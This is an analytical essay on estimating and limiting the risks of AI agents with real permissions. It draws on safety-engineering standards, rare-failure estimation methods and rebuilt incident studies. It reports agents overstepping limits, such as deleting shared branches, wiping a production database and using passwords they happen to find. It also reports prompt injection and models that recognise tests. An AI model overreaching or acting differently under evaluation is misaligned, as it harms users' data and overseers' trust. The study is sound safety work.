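Whether an error can be undone often matters more than its immediate cost. The shop can sometimes recover a wrong refund, and it can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it can't take back leaked customer data. Suppose good backups cut the cost of a corruption to $4,000, which makes B's expected loss about the same as A's. The worst 5% of B's months would still cost about $4,500, seven times as much as the worst 5% of A's, but most shops could survive that, so the difference would matter much less. Making errors reversible is valuable partly because it lets the shop go back to comparing averages.

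The shop's accounts also leave out harm to other people. If B leaked 20,000 home addresses, the customers would bear most of the harm, although they never agreed to the risk and get little of the saving. A shop is entitled to risk its own money, but odds in its favour don't entitle it to risk its customers' privacy. Industries that can kill bystanders often set a separate limit on how often an accident may happen. IGEM, the British institution of gas engineers, does this for accidents that could kill several people, regardless of who the victims would be.

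It is probably sensible for most shops to use both measures, first ruling out any agent whose bad months the shop or its customers couldn't bear, then choosing the remaining agent with the lowest expected loss. Rockafellar and Uryasev use the opposite order for investment portfolios, accepting only those that meet a required expected return and then minimising CVaR among them.

### How safety engineers set tolerated rates

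Aviation regulators decide how severe a failure would be and then how often they will tolerate it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying large aircraft, has five classes of severity. Failures in the lowest class have no effect on safety and no limit on their probability. The other four have limits:

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest tolerated probability per flight hour |
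|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

Rabanser and colleagues, like many others, cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The limit applies to each way an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically, not to the aircraft as a whole. It comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. The regulators estimated the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one per billion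 hours for each. The FAA warns that these figures are not goals for the accident rate.

Each step up in severity lowers the tolerated rate about 100-fold. If each class of failure is about 100 times as bad as the one below it, this is the same as limiting expected loss. But the FAA adds a rule that expected loss wouldn't justify. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. An agent that can write to the only copy of a database would break this rule, since one bad command could destroy it. If the shop keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, two things have to go wrong before the data is lost.

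The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) takes a related approach in IEC 61508, its standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. The standard sets failure rates for the protective system rather than the equipment it guards. In a late draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) defined four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts only occasionally, SIL 1 means that it fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For a system that works continuously, SIL 4 means between one dangerous failure per billion hours and one per 100 million hours.

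Rabanser and colleagues say that SIL 4 requires a failure probability below one in 100,000. In the IEC's draft, however, one in 100,000 is the lowest probability anyone may claim, because the IEC considered it the limit of what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

The same reasoning applies to B. Suppose the shop would tolerate one corruption in 10 million tasks. B attempts one in every 10,000 tasks, so the safeguard between B and the database can fail at most once in 1,000 attempts, which is the borderline between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A clerk's approval would probably not be reliable enough. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that a plant operator who needs to act will fail to take the right action about one time in 10, or at best one in 100.

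### Why the figures do not transfer to agents

The simplest obstacle is the unit, failures per hour. If B does ten tasks an hour, it corrupts the database about once in 1,000 hours. If it does 1,000 tasks an hour, it does so about once in ten hours, even though its error rate per task is the same. The severity classes don't fit either. Losing a shop's database is serious, but far less so than a plane crash, and a shop that demanded one failure per billion hours would be paying for safety it doesn't need.

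A deeper problem is that the figures suit parts that fail at random, such as valves and sensors. IEC accepts that engineers can check its targets numerically only for hardware, and it relies on judgement and good practice for mistakes in design and software. Lundteigen and Rausand likewise teach in *Concepts and Requirements* that failure probabilities are not enough for systems that depend heavily on software. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process that checks whether the requirements are complete and the design meets them. This process has to be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe. Nobody can carry out these checks for a language model, because there is no complete list of requirements for its behaviour.

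An agent may be more like a pilot than a valve, because it interprets a situation and decides what to do. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crews' errors, and instead asks whether a crew would notice the problem, have time to respond, and manage without exceptional skill. Agents are easier to study than pilots in one respect, because a shop can run the same agent on the same task thousands of times. But the results hold only for the kinds of task the shop tests, and a dishonest customer may look for the cases it left out.

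The FAA's method transfers to AI agents better than its figures do. Before it sees how any agent performs, a company can decide what rate of database corruption it would accept, so that an impressive demonstration doesn't lower its standards. It can protect its most valuable records with more than one safeguard. It can also copy how the FAA treats new kinds of system that lack good data. Manufacturers build in extra caution at first and may relax some of it once experience in service justifies it, for example by lengthening the time between checks.

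### Frequent small errors

Agent A's $10 errors cost the shop $6,000 a year, and a company that gave the agent a million tasks a month would lose $500,000 a month. Most of the violations Rabanser and colleagues observed were low or moderate in severity, so many shops may lose more to small errors than to disasters. Expected loss accounts for these small errors well as long as the $10 estimate is right.

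That estimate assumes that somebody notices and corrects each error. Suppose instead that an agent edits 1,000 customer records a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong without anyone noticing. After three years, the agent has made 180 incorrect edits. None of them would prompt an investigation, but the warehouse ships parcels to the addresses in these records, and the agent relies on the same records when it answers later questions, so one wrong entry can cause several more errors.

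Small errors can also become impossible to undo. If the shop keeps backups for 90 days, an error that goes unnoticed for longer is in every copy. The shop should check a sample of recent edits well before the oldest clean backup expires.

The FAA applies similar logic to hidden faults in aircraft. It expects manufacturers to eliminate significant ones where practical and otherwise to limit how long they can last. One accepted method is to keep the fault's hourly rate, multiplied by the hours it could go undetected, to no more than one in 1,000. A fault that arises once in 10,000 hours could then go undetected for up to ten hours. A shop doesn't need to be so strict, but it too should check more often for silent errors that happen more often.

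Frequent small errors use up a reviewer's attention, which can make a large one more likely to get through. B makes 99 ordinary errors for every corruption. A clerk who has spent months fixing typing mistakes may well approve the edit that destroys the database. HSE advises plants to raise alarms only about matters that deserve an operator's attention, and to design alarm systems that don't overwhelm operators even in an emergency. If the same clerk has to catch both kinds of error, preventing a small one is worth more than the $10 it saves.

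### Whether the worst case would forbid everything

Judging agents only by the worst conceivable outcome would rule out almost every permission, because almost any agent could conceivably do something terrible. CVaR and the aviation limits both take probability into account as well. The FAA certifies aircraft that could crash, provided that each way their systems could cause a crash is sufficiently improbable.

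Permissions also have very different worst cases, and the shop can limit most of them. If the agent can refund no more than $500 a day, the shop can't lose more than $15,000 to wrong refunds in a 30-day month, however often the agent errs and even if someone is trying to trick it. A shop that can afford to lose $15,000 doesn't need to know the error rate precisely before granting that permission. If the agent only drafts replies for a clerk to send, the worst case is even smaller.

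Refusing a permission has its own risks, because somebody else then has to do the work, and a tired clerk can delete the wrong records too. The shop should compare the agent's bad months with the clerk's, not with perfection.

The objection is strongest for permissions whose worst case has no obvious limit, such as deleting records in bulk. Even there, the shop can often change the permission instead of refusing it, for example by delaying each deletion for a week so that someone can cancel it. If it can't, its decision depends on how likely the agent is to make a disastrous edit.

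## How rare failures are estimated before they happen

The most direct way to learn how often an agent would corrupt a database is to give it many tasks on a copy and count the corruptions. If corruption is rare, the count will usually be zero. But an agent with no corruptions in 1,000 tasks may still corrupt the database once in every 2,000, so whoever sets its permissions needs to know how high the true rate could be even when a test finds no corruptions.

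### The rule of three

Suppose each task has the same probability p of a corruption and the tasks are independent. The probability of n tasks without a corruption is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

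Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that an agent corrupts the database less than once in 10,000 tasks, the shop needs about 30,000 tasks without a corruption. If one corruption occurs, it needs about 47,000 tasks in total. The test can also fail good agents, because an agent ten times safer than the target still has a 26% chance of at least one corruption in 30,000 tasks.

The rule shows how little a clean trial in the shop could establish:

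| Rate to rule out | Why it matters to the shop | Clean tasks needed | Time at 1,000 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Agent B would lose about $50,000 a month | 6,000 | 6 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | Agent B's actual rate | 30,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 250,000 | Agent B would cost the same as agent A | 750,000 | 62.5 years |
| 1 in 10 million | The rate the shop would tolerate | 30 million | 2,500 years |

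Suppliers usually replace their models within 2.5 years, and a new model starts with no record. The shop would have to run most of these tasks in a simulation.

Published safety tests have the same limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a model never misgraded in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 930 runs. In the paper's own example, a model writes code to compare two secret tokens. It fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, which can leak the secret through small differences in running time. The paper compares the model before and after training on secure code. Running each version 2,000 times typically produced no failures, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. Finding out took a few hundred thousand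 runs.

The rule also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones. Running 1,000 tasks 30 times each gives weaker evidence than running 30,000 different tasks, because an unusual request that causes a failure may not be among the 1,000.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at the same time would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

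Engineers fix the failures they find, and reliability growth models use the improvement after each fix to predict how reliable the final program will be. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

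In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that combining test results with other evidence, such as the system's structure and good development practice, raises the reliability that engineers can justify, but not enough to validate ultra-high dependability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

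Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years.

Testing can still be useful for more modest targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also identify a favorable case, in which a system receives inputs slowly but engineers can test it quickly. If a program handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, even their one-in-a-billion target needs only 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because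 flight software handles ten or more inputs a second.

A shop's agent is closer to the favorable case. Suppose a simulated task takes ten minutes and the shop can run 1,000 simulations at once. It could then finish 750,000 tasks in just over five days, and a script could check the database after each one. But at 20 cents a task, the test would cost $150,000, which is more than the corruption it is meant to guard against would cost. A supplier could share the cost of testing among many customers, but the result would apply only to the configuration that was tested. Methods that need fewer runs would be valuable even where direct testing is possible.

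### Extrapolating from near misses

A test run with no failures doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of that information by assigning each request a failure probability, which is the share of repeated attempts that go wrong. Most requests may be almost entirely safe while a few are much riskier, and the riskiest account for much of the danger in a large deployment.

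Their method borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of every request in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the rarer requests that a larger deployment would contain.

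Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of making the agent corrupt the database, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. If the scores follow a straight line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, and about 1 in 50 for the riskiest of 100,000.

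Jones and colleagues tested the extreme value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a shop deciding whether to grant a permission.

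The forecast fails if deployment contains a risky kind of request that the test set lacks. If the shop tests 1,000 address changes and refunds, a line fitted to those scores can't predict what happens when a customer asks to merge two accounts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that such errors occur with real requests. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and tried to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

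They identify two other sources of error. The highest scores in a small sample are partly luck, which tends to make the forecast too high. The true relationship may also be a curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. A shop therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

### Training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small group and a large one, and use the small group to forecast the large group's highest risk scores. They then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

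In one experiment, a language model plays a game in which it must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts are attacks that a computer search has optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 almost always contains at least one, so the original forecast was usually too low. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen, compared with a factor of less than six for ordinary safety training.

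In the other main experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, which tests a sequence of actions rather than one reply. Training for forecastability reduced forecast error by a factor of 14, but simply training the agent to perform better did about as well. Training for forecastability did better only when each forecast was also corrected for its usual bias. With that correction, it reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for performance training.

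A model can become easier to forecast by becoming worse. In an early version of the password game, the forecast error fell but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking the training signal whenever following it would raise a risk score. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. To test for this, they checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

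The largest language model they trained has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training also helps only with kinds of task the developer can include in it. The shop couldn't do this training on a model it rents. It could ask whether the supplier has done it, but it would still need a forecast for its own tasks.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling tests an altered version of the agent that fails more often, then weights each failure by how much less likely the original agent is to produce the same run. Suppose an altered version of agent B corrupts the database in one task out of ten. In 1,000 runs, the shop would see about 100 corruptions. If the original agent were 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those 100 runs, each would count as a thousandth of a corruption. The total would be 0.1 corruptions in 1,000 runs, or one in 10,000, which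 is B's actual rate.

Each failure gets a weight of p/q, where p is the original model's probability of producing that exact output and q is the altered model's probability. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. It is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the altered model by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward unsafe replies. The paper tests five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Importance sampling generally matched the results of this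 brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

Steering requires examples of the failure, which may be unavailable if the failure is very rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training the altered model toward a related goal that is easier to measure. For example, if the failure is gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the paper suggests rewarding the delete command alone. A penalty keeps the altered model from moving too far from the original.

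The researchers tested the method on harmless events whose probability they could calculate accurately, such as whether a story contains a particular word. Some occurred less than once in 100 million stories. For one group of events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including training, direct sampling would have taken about 950 times as much compute as the method. For more common events, training can use more compute than it saves. For an event that happened about once in 400 stories, the method used about 60 times as much compute as direct sampling.

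Importance sampling offers large savings, but it can miss failures if the altered model fails in different ways from the original, and nothing in the sample shows that they are missing. Reichherzer and colleagues found this in code that models wrote. On one task, the original model failed about once in 8,000 runs, but none of its failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures, and the importance sampling estimate of the failure rate was about 75 times too low.

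Reichherzer and colleagues' own method, ALE, avoids some of these misses. It reverses the effect of a model's safety training and pushes further in the same direction until failures are common. It then measures how fast the failure rate is rising at that point and extends the trend back to the trained model. With about 1,000 checked runs for each comparison, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. But ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, and on one task its estimate was about eight times too low. The tests also covered only one 8-billion-parameter model on short pieces of code.

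These methods can also be hard for the shop to use, because they need the model's weights or its full token probabilities, which suppliers of commercial models often don't provide. Extrapolation can instead work from repeated runs alone, but running 1,000 requests 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, more than the 30,000 the shop would need to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 directly.

### When the test differs from the job

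All these estimates apply only to the tasks tested, and small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request, the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to about one in five. A deliberate attacker would search for such wordings, so an estimate from ordinary requests is of little use for predicting how often attacks would succeed.

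Jones and colleagues suggest building a realistic test set from past requests or a small trial. They also propose continuing to forecast after deployment, because the newest requests can reveal changes that the test set missed. Continued forecasting seems particularly useful for a shop, whose customers may ask different questions after it adds a product or changes its returns policy.

Most of the evidence also comes from single outputs. Yang and colleagues studied texts of at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words), while an agent may produce many thousands during one task. Importance sampling becomes harder with length because the weights multiply. If the altered model makes each token 10% more likely than the original does, the whole output is about 117 times as likely after 50 tokens and more than 10⁴¹ times as likely after 1,000. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. Conversations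 are harder still because the customer's reply to each message has to be simulated.

It may help to break a long failure into stages and estimate each one separately. Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, does this by multiplying the probabilities of several more common steps. Suppose the agent corrupts the database only if it chooses a bulk edit, then selects the wrong records, then ignores a warning. If each step has a 1 in 20 chance once the previous one has happened, the full sequence has a 1 in 8,000 chance. The shop can estimate each step from a few hundred runs that start at that step. The estimate will be too low if the agent can corrupt the database by a route that skips one of the steps. Engineers usually need a numerical measure of how close a run is to failure, and *SCARCE* (2026) tries to learn one from data. Its best-documented success is in recognising handwritten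 digits, which is very different from an agent's work. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reported more signs that the model knew when OpenAI was evaluating it. A model that recognises a test may not behave any better during it. But if it does, extra test runs only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, not at work, and neither the rule of three nor the newer methods can correct for the difference. The shop can make tests harder to recognise by using real past cases and realistic data, and it can compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour at work.

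### Deciding with a loose bound

If the shop can't show that corruptions are rare enough, it can calculate how much each one could cost without making Agent B more expensive than Agent A. Agent A costs 50 cents a task. Agent B's ordinary errors cost about 10 cents a task, which leaves 40 cents for corruptions. After 6,000 clean tasks, the corruption rate could still be one in 2,000, so the shop should make sure that a corruption can't cost more than about $800. After 30,000 clean tasks, the limit rises to about $4,000.

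Reducing the damage is often easier than gathering more evidence. If a backup cuts the cost of a corruption from $100,000 to $4,000, the number of clean tasks needed falls from 750,000 to 30,000. The shop might get a similar benefit by letting the agent edit only a few records at a time.

A separate safeguard helps even more because the shop can test it apart from the agent. To show that corruptions happen less than once in 10 million tasks by testing the whole system, the shop would need 30 million tasks without a corruption. With a separate safeguard, it could first run 30,000 tasks without an attempted corruption, to show that the agent attempts one less than once in 10,000 tasks. It could then send the safeguard 3,000 destructive commands and, if all are blocked, conclude that fewer than one in 1,000 get through. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, rather than 95%.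 This works only if the test commands are like those the agent would write. An altered agent that fails often could supply them.

An upper bound is pessimistic. After 6,000 clean tasks, an agent that would never corrupt the database gets the same bound as one that has been lucky, and the bound for a new agent with no record is 100%. Experience with similar agents can justify a lower estimate, which the shop can reasonably use for errors it can reverse, correcting it as results come in. For errors it can't reverse, the shop should use the upper bound, because it may not get a chance to correct the estimate. This matters even more if it chooses agents by CVaR, since nearly all the uncertainty is about the worst months.

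Some permissions will fail this test however well the agent performs. If an agent could send every customer's address to a stranger, a backup wouldn't limit the harm, and the shop may not be able to run enough failure-free tasks to show that the risk is acceptable. The shop can still let the agent read one customer's record at a time, which limits what a single mistake can disclose.

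## Slips, mistakes and overreach

A failure rate does not show how to reduce it. If the shop's agent pays 20 wrong refunds in every 1,000, it may be mistyping amounts, misreading the returns policy or ignoring the refund limit, and fixing one would do little about the others. Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied human accidents, and their categories of error are a useful place to start.

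### How psychologists classify human error

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action the person did not intend. In Norman's theory, people carry out familiar tasks through schemas, or stored routines. The intention to drive home activates a schema for the trip, which activates smaller schemas for starting the car and making each turn. Each of these runs when the conditions are right. Norman traces slips to three sources: a badly formed intention, the wrong schema becoming active, or a schema running at the wrong time. A driver who heads for the office on a Saturday, because the commute is a stronger routine than the trip they intended, has activated the wrong schema.

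A mistake is a deliberate action that follows from a wrong belief or a bad plan. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) points out that people therefore notice mistakes only when the consequences appear. Sending a text to the wrong person by accident is a slip, while sending it to an old number in the belief that it is current is a mistake.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen classified behaviour by how much thought it takes. De Montfort University's *Types of Error* summarises his three levels:

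- Skill-based behaviour is well practised and largely automatic, like typing.
- Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule to a familiar situation, as when a clerk refunds a cracked kettle because the policy covers damage.
- Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, such as two customers claiming the same order.

James Reason, a British psychologist, brought these ideas together. In his scheme, slips and lapses spoil the execution of a sound plan. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. Mistakes are faults in the plan itself, and they can be rule-based or knowledge-based. Violations are deliberate departures from a rule, usually without any wish to do harm. A clerk who skips an identity check to shorten the queue commits a violation. (A recent review by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in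 Risk-Informed Decision Making*, places lapses in the planning stage, which looks wrong, since a person can forget a step of a perfectly good plan.)

In *The Human Contribution*, Reason also argues that a person's situation matters at least as much as their psychology in triggering an error and shaping its form.

### Why the kind of error matters

Each kind of error has its own remedy. The shop's agent could make all of them:

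| Kind | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Enters $400 for a $40 refund | Software that compares the amount with the order total |
| Lapse | Loses track of an instruction from early in a long conversation | Repeating the instruction, or storing it outside the conversation |
| Rule-based mistake | Applies the policy for faulty goods to a customer who changed his mind | A clearer policy, with examples |
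| Knowledge-based mistake | Merges the records of a father and son who share a name | The missing information, and a way to undo the merge |
| Violation | Splits a $90 refund in two to avoid a $50 approval limit | A limit on the total, which software outside the model enforces |

Two agents with the same error rate may therefore need different treatment. Suppose the 20 wrong refunds in every 1,000 are all independent slips. The shop could run each request twice and pay only if the two amounts agree. Both runs would be wrong on about 0.4 requests per 1,000, so at most that many wrong refunds would go out, and a clerk would have to settle about 39 disagreements. If the agent has misread the returns policy instead, both runs will agree on the wrong amount, and all 20 wrong refunds will go out. Rewriting the policy would probably fix the misreading, but it wouldn't prevent slips such as mistyped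 amounts.

The same difference affects whether an agent can catch its own errors. A second look may reveal a slip, because the result differs from the plan. A mistake matches the plan, so an agent that checks its work against the same wrong belief will probably approve it.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that decides which of a programming agent's actions need to be blocked. It gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

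- Overeager behaviour, or overreach. The agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.
- An honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far the effects of an action will spread, perhaps because it takes a shared resource for a test copy.
- Prompt injection. Instructions planted in a file or web page redirect the agent. Testers measure this weakness by the share of such attacks that succeed.
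- Misalignment. The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it did not see this in practice, although it tests every model for it.

Honest mistakes fit Reason's scheme easily, and misalignment resembles sabotage. Prompt injection has no exact human equivalent, though it is similar to a fraudster deceiving a clerk. Overreach is harder to place because it is a violation if the agent knows the limit and ignores it, but a mistake if the agent misjudges what the user wants. Anthropic's list does not include slips.

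Anthropic observes that the same defence, blocking the action, works in all four cases. That is true for a gateway deciding on a single tool call. But whoever runs the agent then has to decide what to change, and an unclear instruction, a planted web page and a model with its own goals call for very different changes.

### An agent told to "clean up old branches"

One of Anthropic's incidents shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. Programmers keep separate lines of work called branches, with local copies on their own machines and remote ones that the team shares on a server. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

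The deletion would be a slip if the agent had meant to delete local branches and typed the wrong command, which seems unlikely because it listed the remote branches first. It would be a mistake if the agent took "old branches" to include the shared ones, or didn't realise that colleagues might need them. It would be a violation if the agent knew of a rule against deleting shared branches, but Anthropic mentions no such rule.

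The agent most likely made a mistake about what the request covered, which led it to overreach. Anthropic uses both descriptions, attributing the deletion of remote branches to a "misinterpreted instruction" and also calling it overeager. A mistake explains how an action came about, and overreach means the action exceeded what the user authorised, so an agent can overreach by sincerely misreading a request.

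An investigator could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time and running the task again:

- Repeat the request unchanged. If the agent rarely deletes remote branches again, the deletion was probably a slip.
- Ask for local branches only. If the agent now leaves the remote ones alone, it had misread the request.
- Add a note that colleagues still use the remote branches. If that stops the agent, it had misjudged the consequences.
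- Forbid the deletion of remote branches. If the agent deletes them anyway, it is behaving as a person does who commits a violation.

A company can take away an agent's right to delete remote branches without knowing whether a deletion was a slip, a mistake or overreach, since the agent then can't delete them for any of these reasons. It needs to know the cause when deciding whether it could safely restore the right after, say, a change to the agent's instructions.

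### Rebuilding real incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to incidents from the news. Its system, ROGUE-AI, collected 253 reports of incidents involving agents and checked them against the most detailed sources available. It then rebuilt 96 incidents offline, some in more than one version, making 108 rebuilds in total. Almost every rebuild has a matched control, which is the same task without the hazard reported as the cause. At the end, ordinary software checks the files, accounts or messages for evidence of harm.

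The effect of a hazard is the harm rate with it minus the harm rate without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it, a difference of about 18 percentage points. Across five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, harm rates were 18% to 33% with the hazard and at most 1% without it. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did somewhat better. On the 63 rebuilds it completed, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

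These percentages don't estimate how often agents fail at work, because every rebuild recreates a situation in which an agent had already failed. The five models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 rebuilds. Wang, Alam and colleagues' overall figure of 89% includes another 39 rebuilds, where reproducing the harm took an older or weaker model, more time, or a detail missing from the first version.

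Of the incidents in the study, 72 had caused harm in the real world, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Only two were prompt injections. By contrast, prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. The most common cause of real harm, with 23 incidents, was a wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient. Another 21 came from "unchecked authority", the study's term for an agent taking a serious step that would normally need someone's approval or a limit. Only seven came from an agent disobeying an explicit rule.

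Attackers remain a serious threat. Rebuilds in which a user had installed a malicious or altered add-on led to harm more often than any other kind, in 49% to 73% of sessions depending on the model. But protecting an agent only against outsiders would not have prevented most of the harm in these reports.

### The Replit deletion

The ROGUE-AI collection includes the Replit deletion of July 2025. The founder of SaaStr had declared a code freeze and told Replit's programming agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the company's production database, which holds the live site's data, and this looked to the founder like a plain violation of those instructions.

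The rebuild suggests that a mistake could have been enough. In it, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo app during a code freeze. The tests share a database with the live site, as a project file documents, and begin by recreating one of its tables. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair, as a careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

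The five models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied widely around that average. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 60 further attempts, although by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, stopped to ask for permission every time, but each was tested in only three sessions.

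Wang, Alam and colleagues had no access to Replit's logs, so they can't establish what the original agent was doing. But they show that an agent can destroy live data through a routine step that doesn't look like a change to the database. They recommend keeping production credentials where the agent can't use them, which protects the data whatever the agent is trying to do.

### Warnings about hazards

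If these failures are mistakes, better information should prevent them. To find out, Wang, Alam and colleagues took the rebuilds that each model had failed most often and changed one element at a time:

| Change | Share of sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note of the same length as the warning | 83% to 98% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
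| The task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |
| A note states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A note states the hazard and its consequence | 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

Repeating the rule probably helped so little because running the tests doesn't look like breaking a freeze. A useful warning has to connect the action to the damage, for instance by stating that the tests will erase the production database. Across the 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, the agent never named the danger before acting, even though in 64 of them it had already read something that revealed the hazard.

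The shop could use the same technique by attaching a message to its address-editing tool: "The warehouse will ship open orders to this address." This takes little effort, but somebody has to know about a hazard before writing a warning. Even with a warning, one model caused harm in as many as 62% of sessions, so the shop should remove the hazard instead where it can.

### Whether agents have intentions

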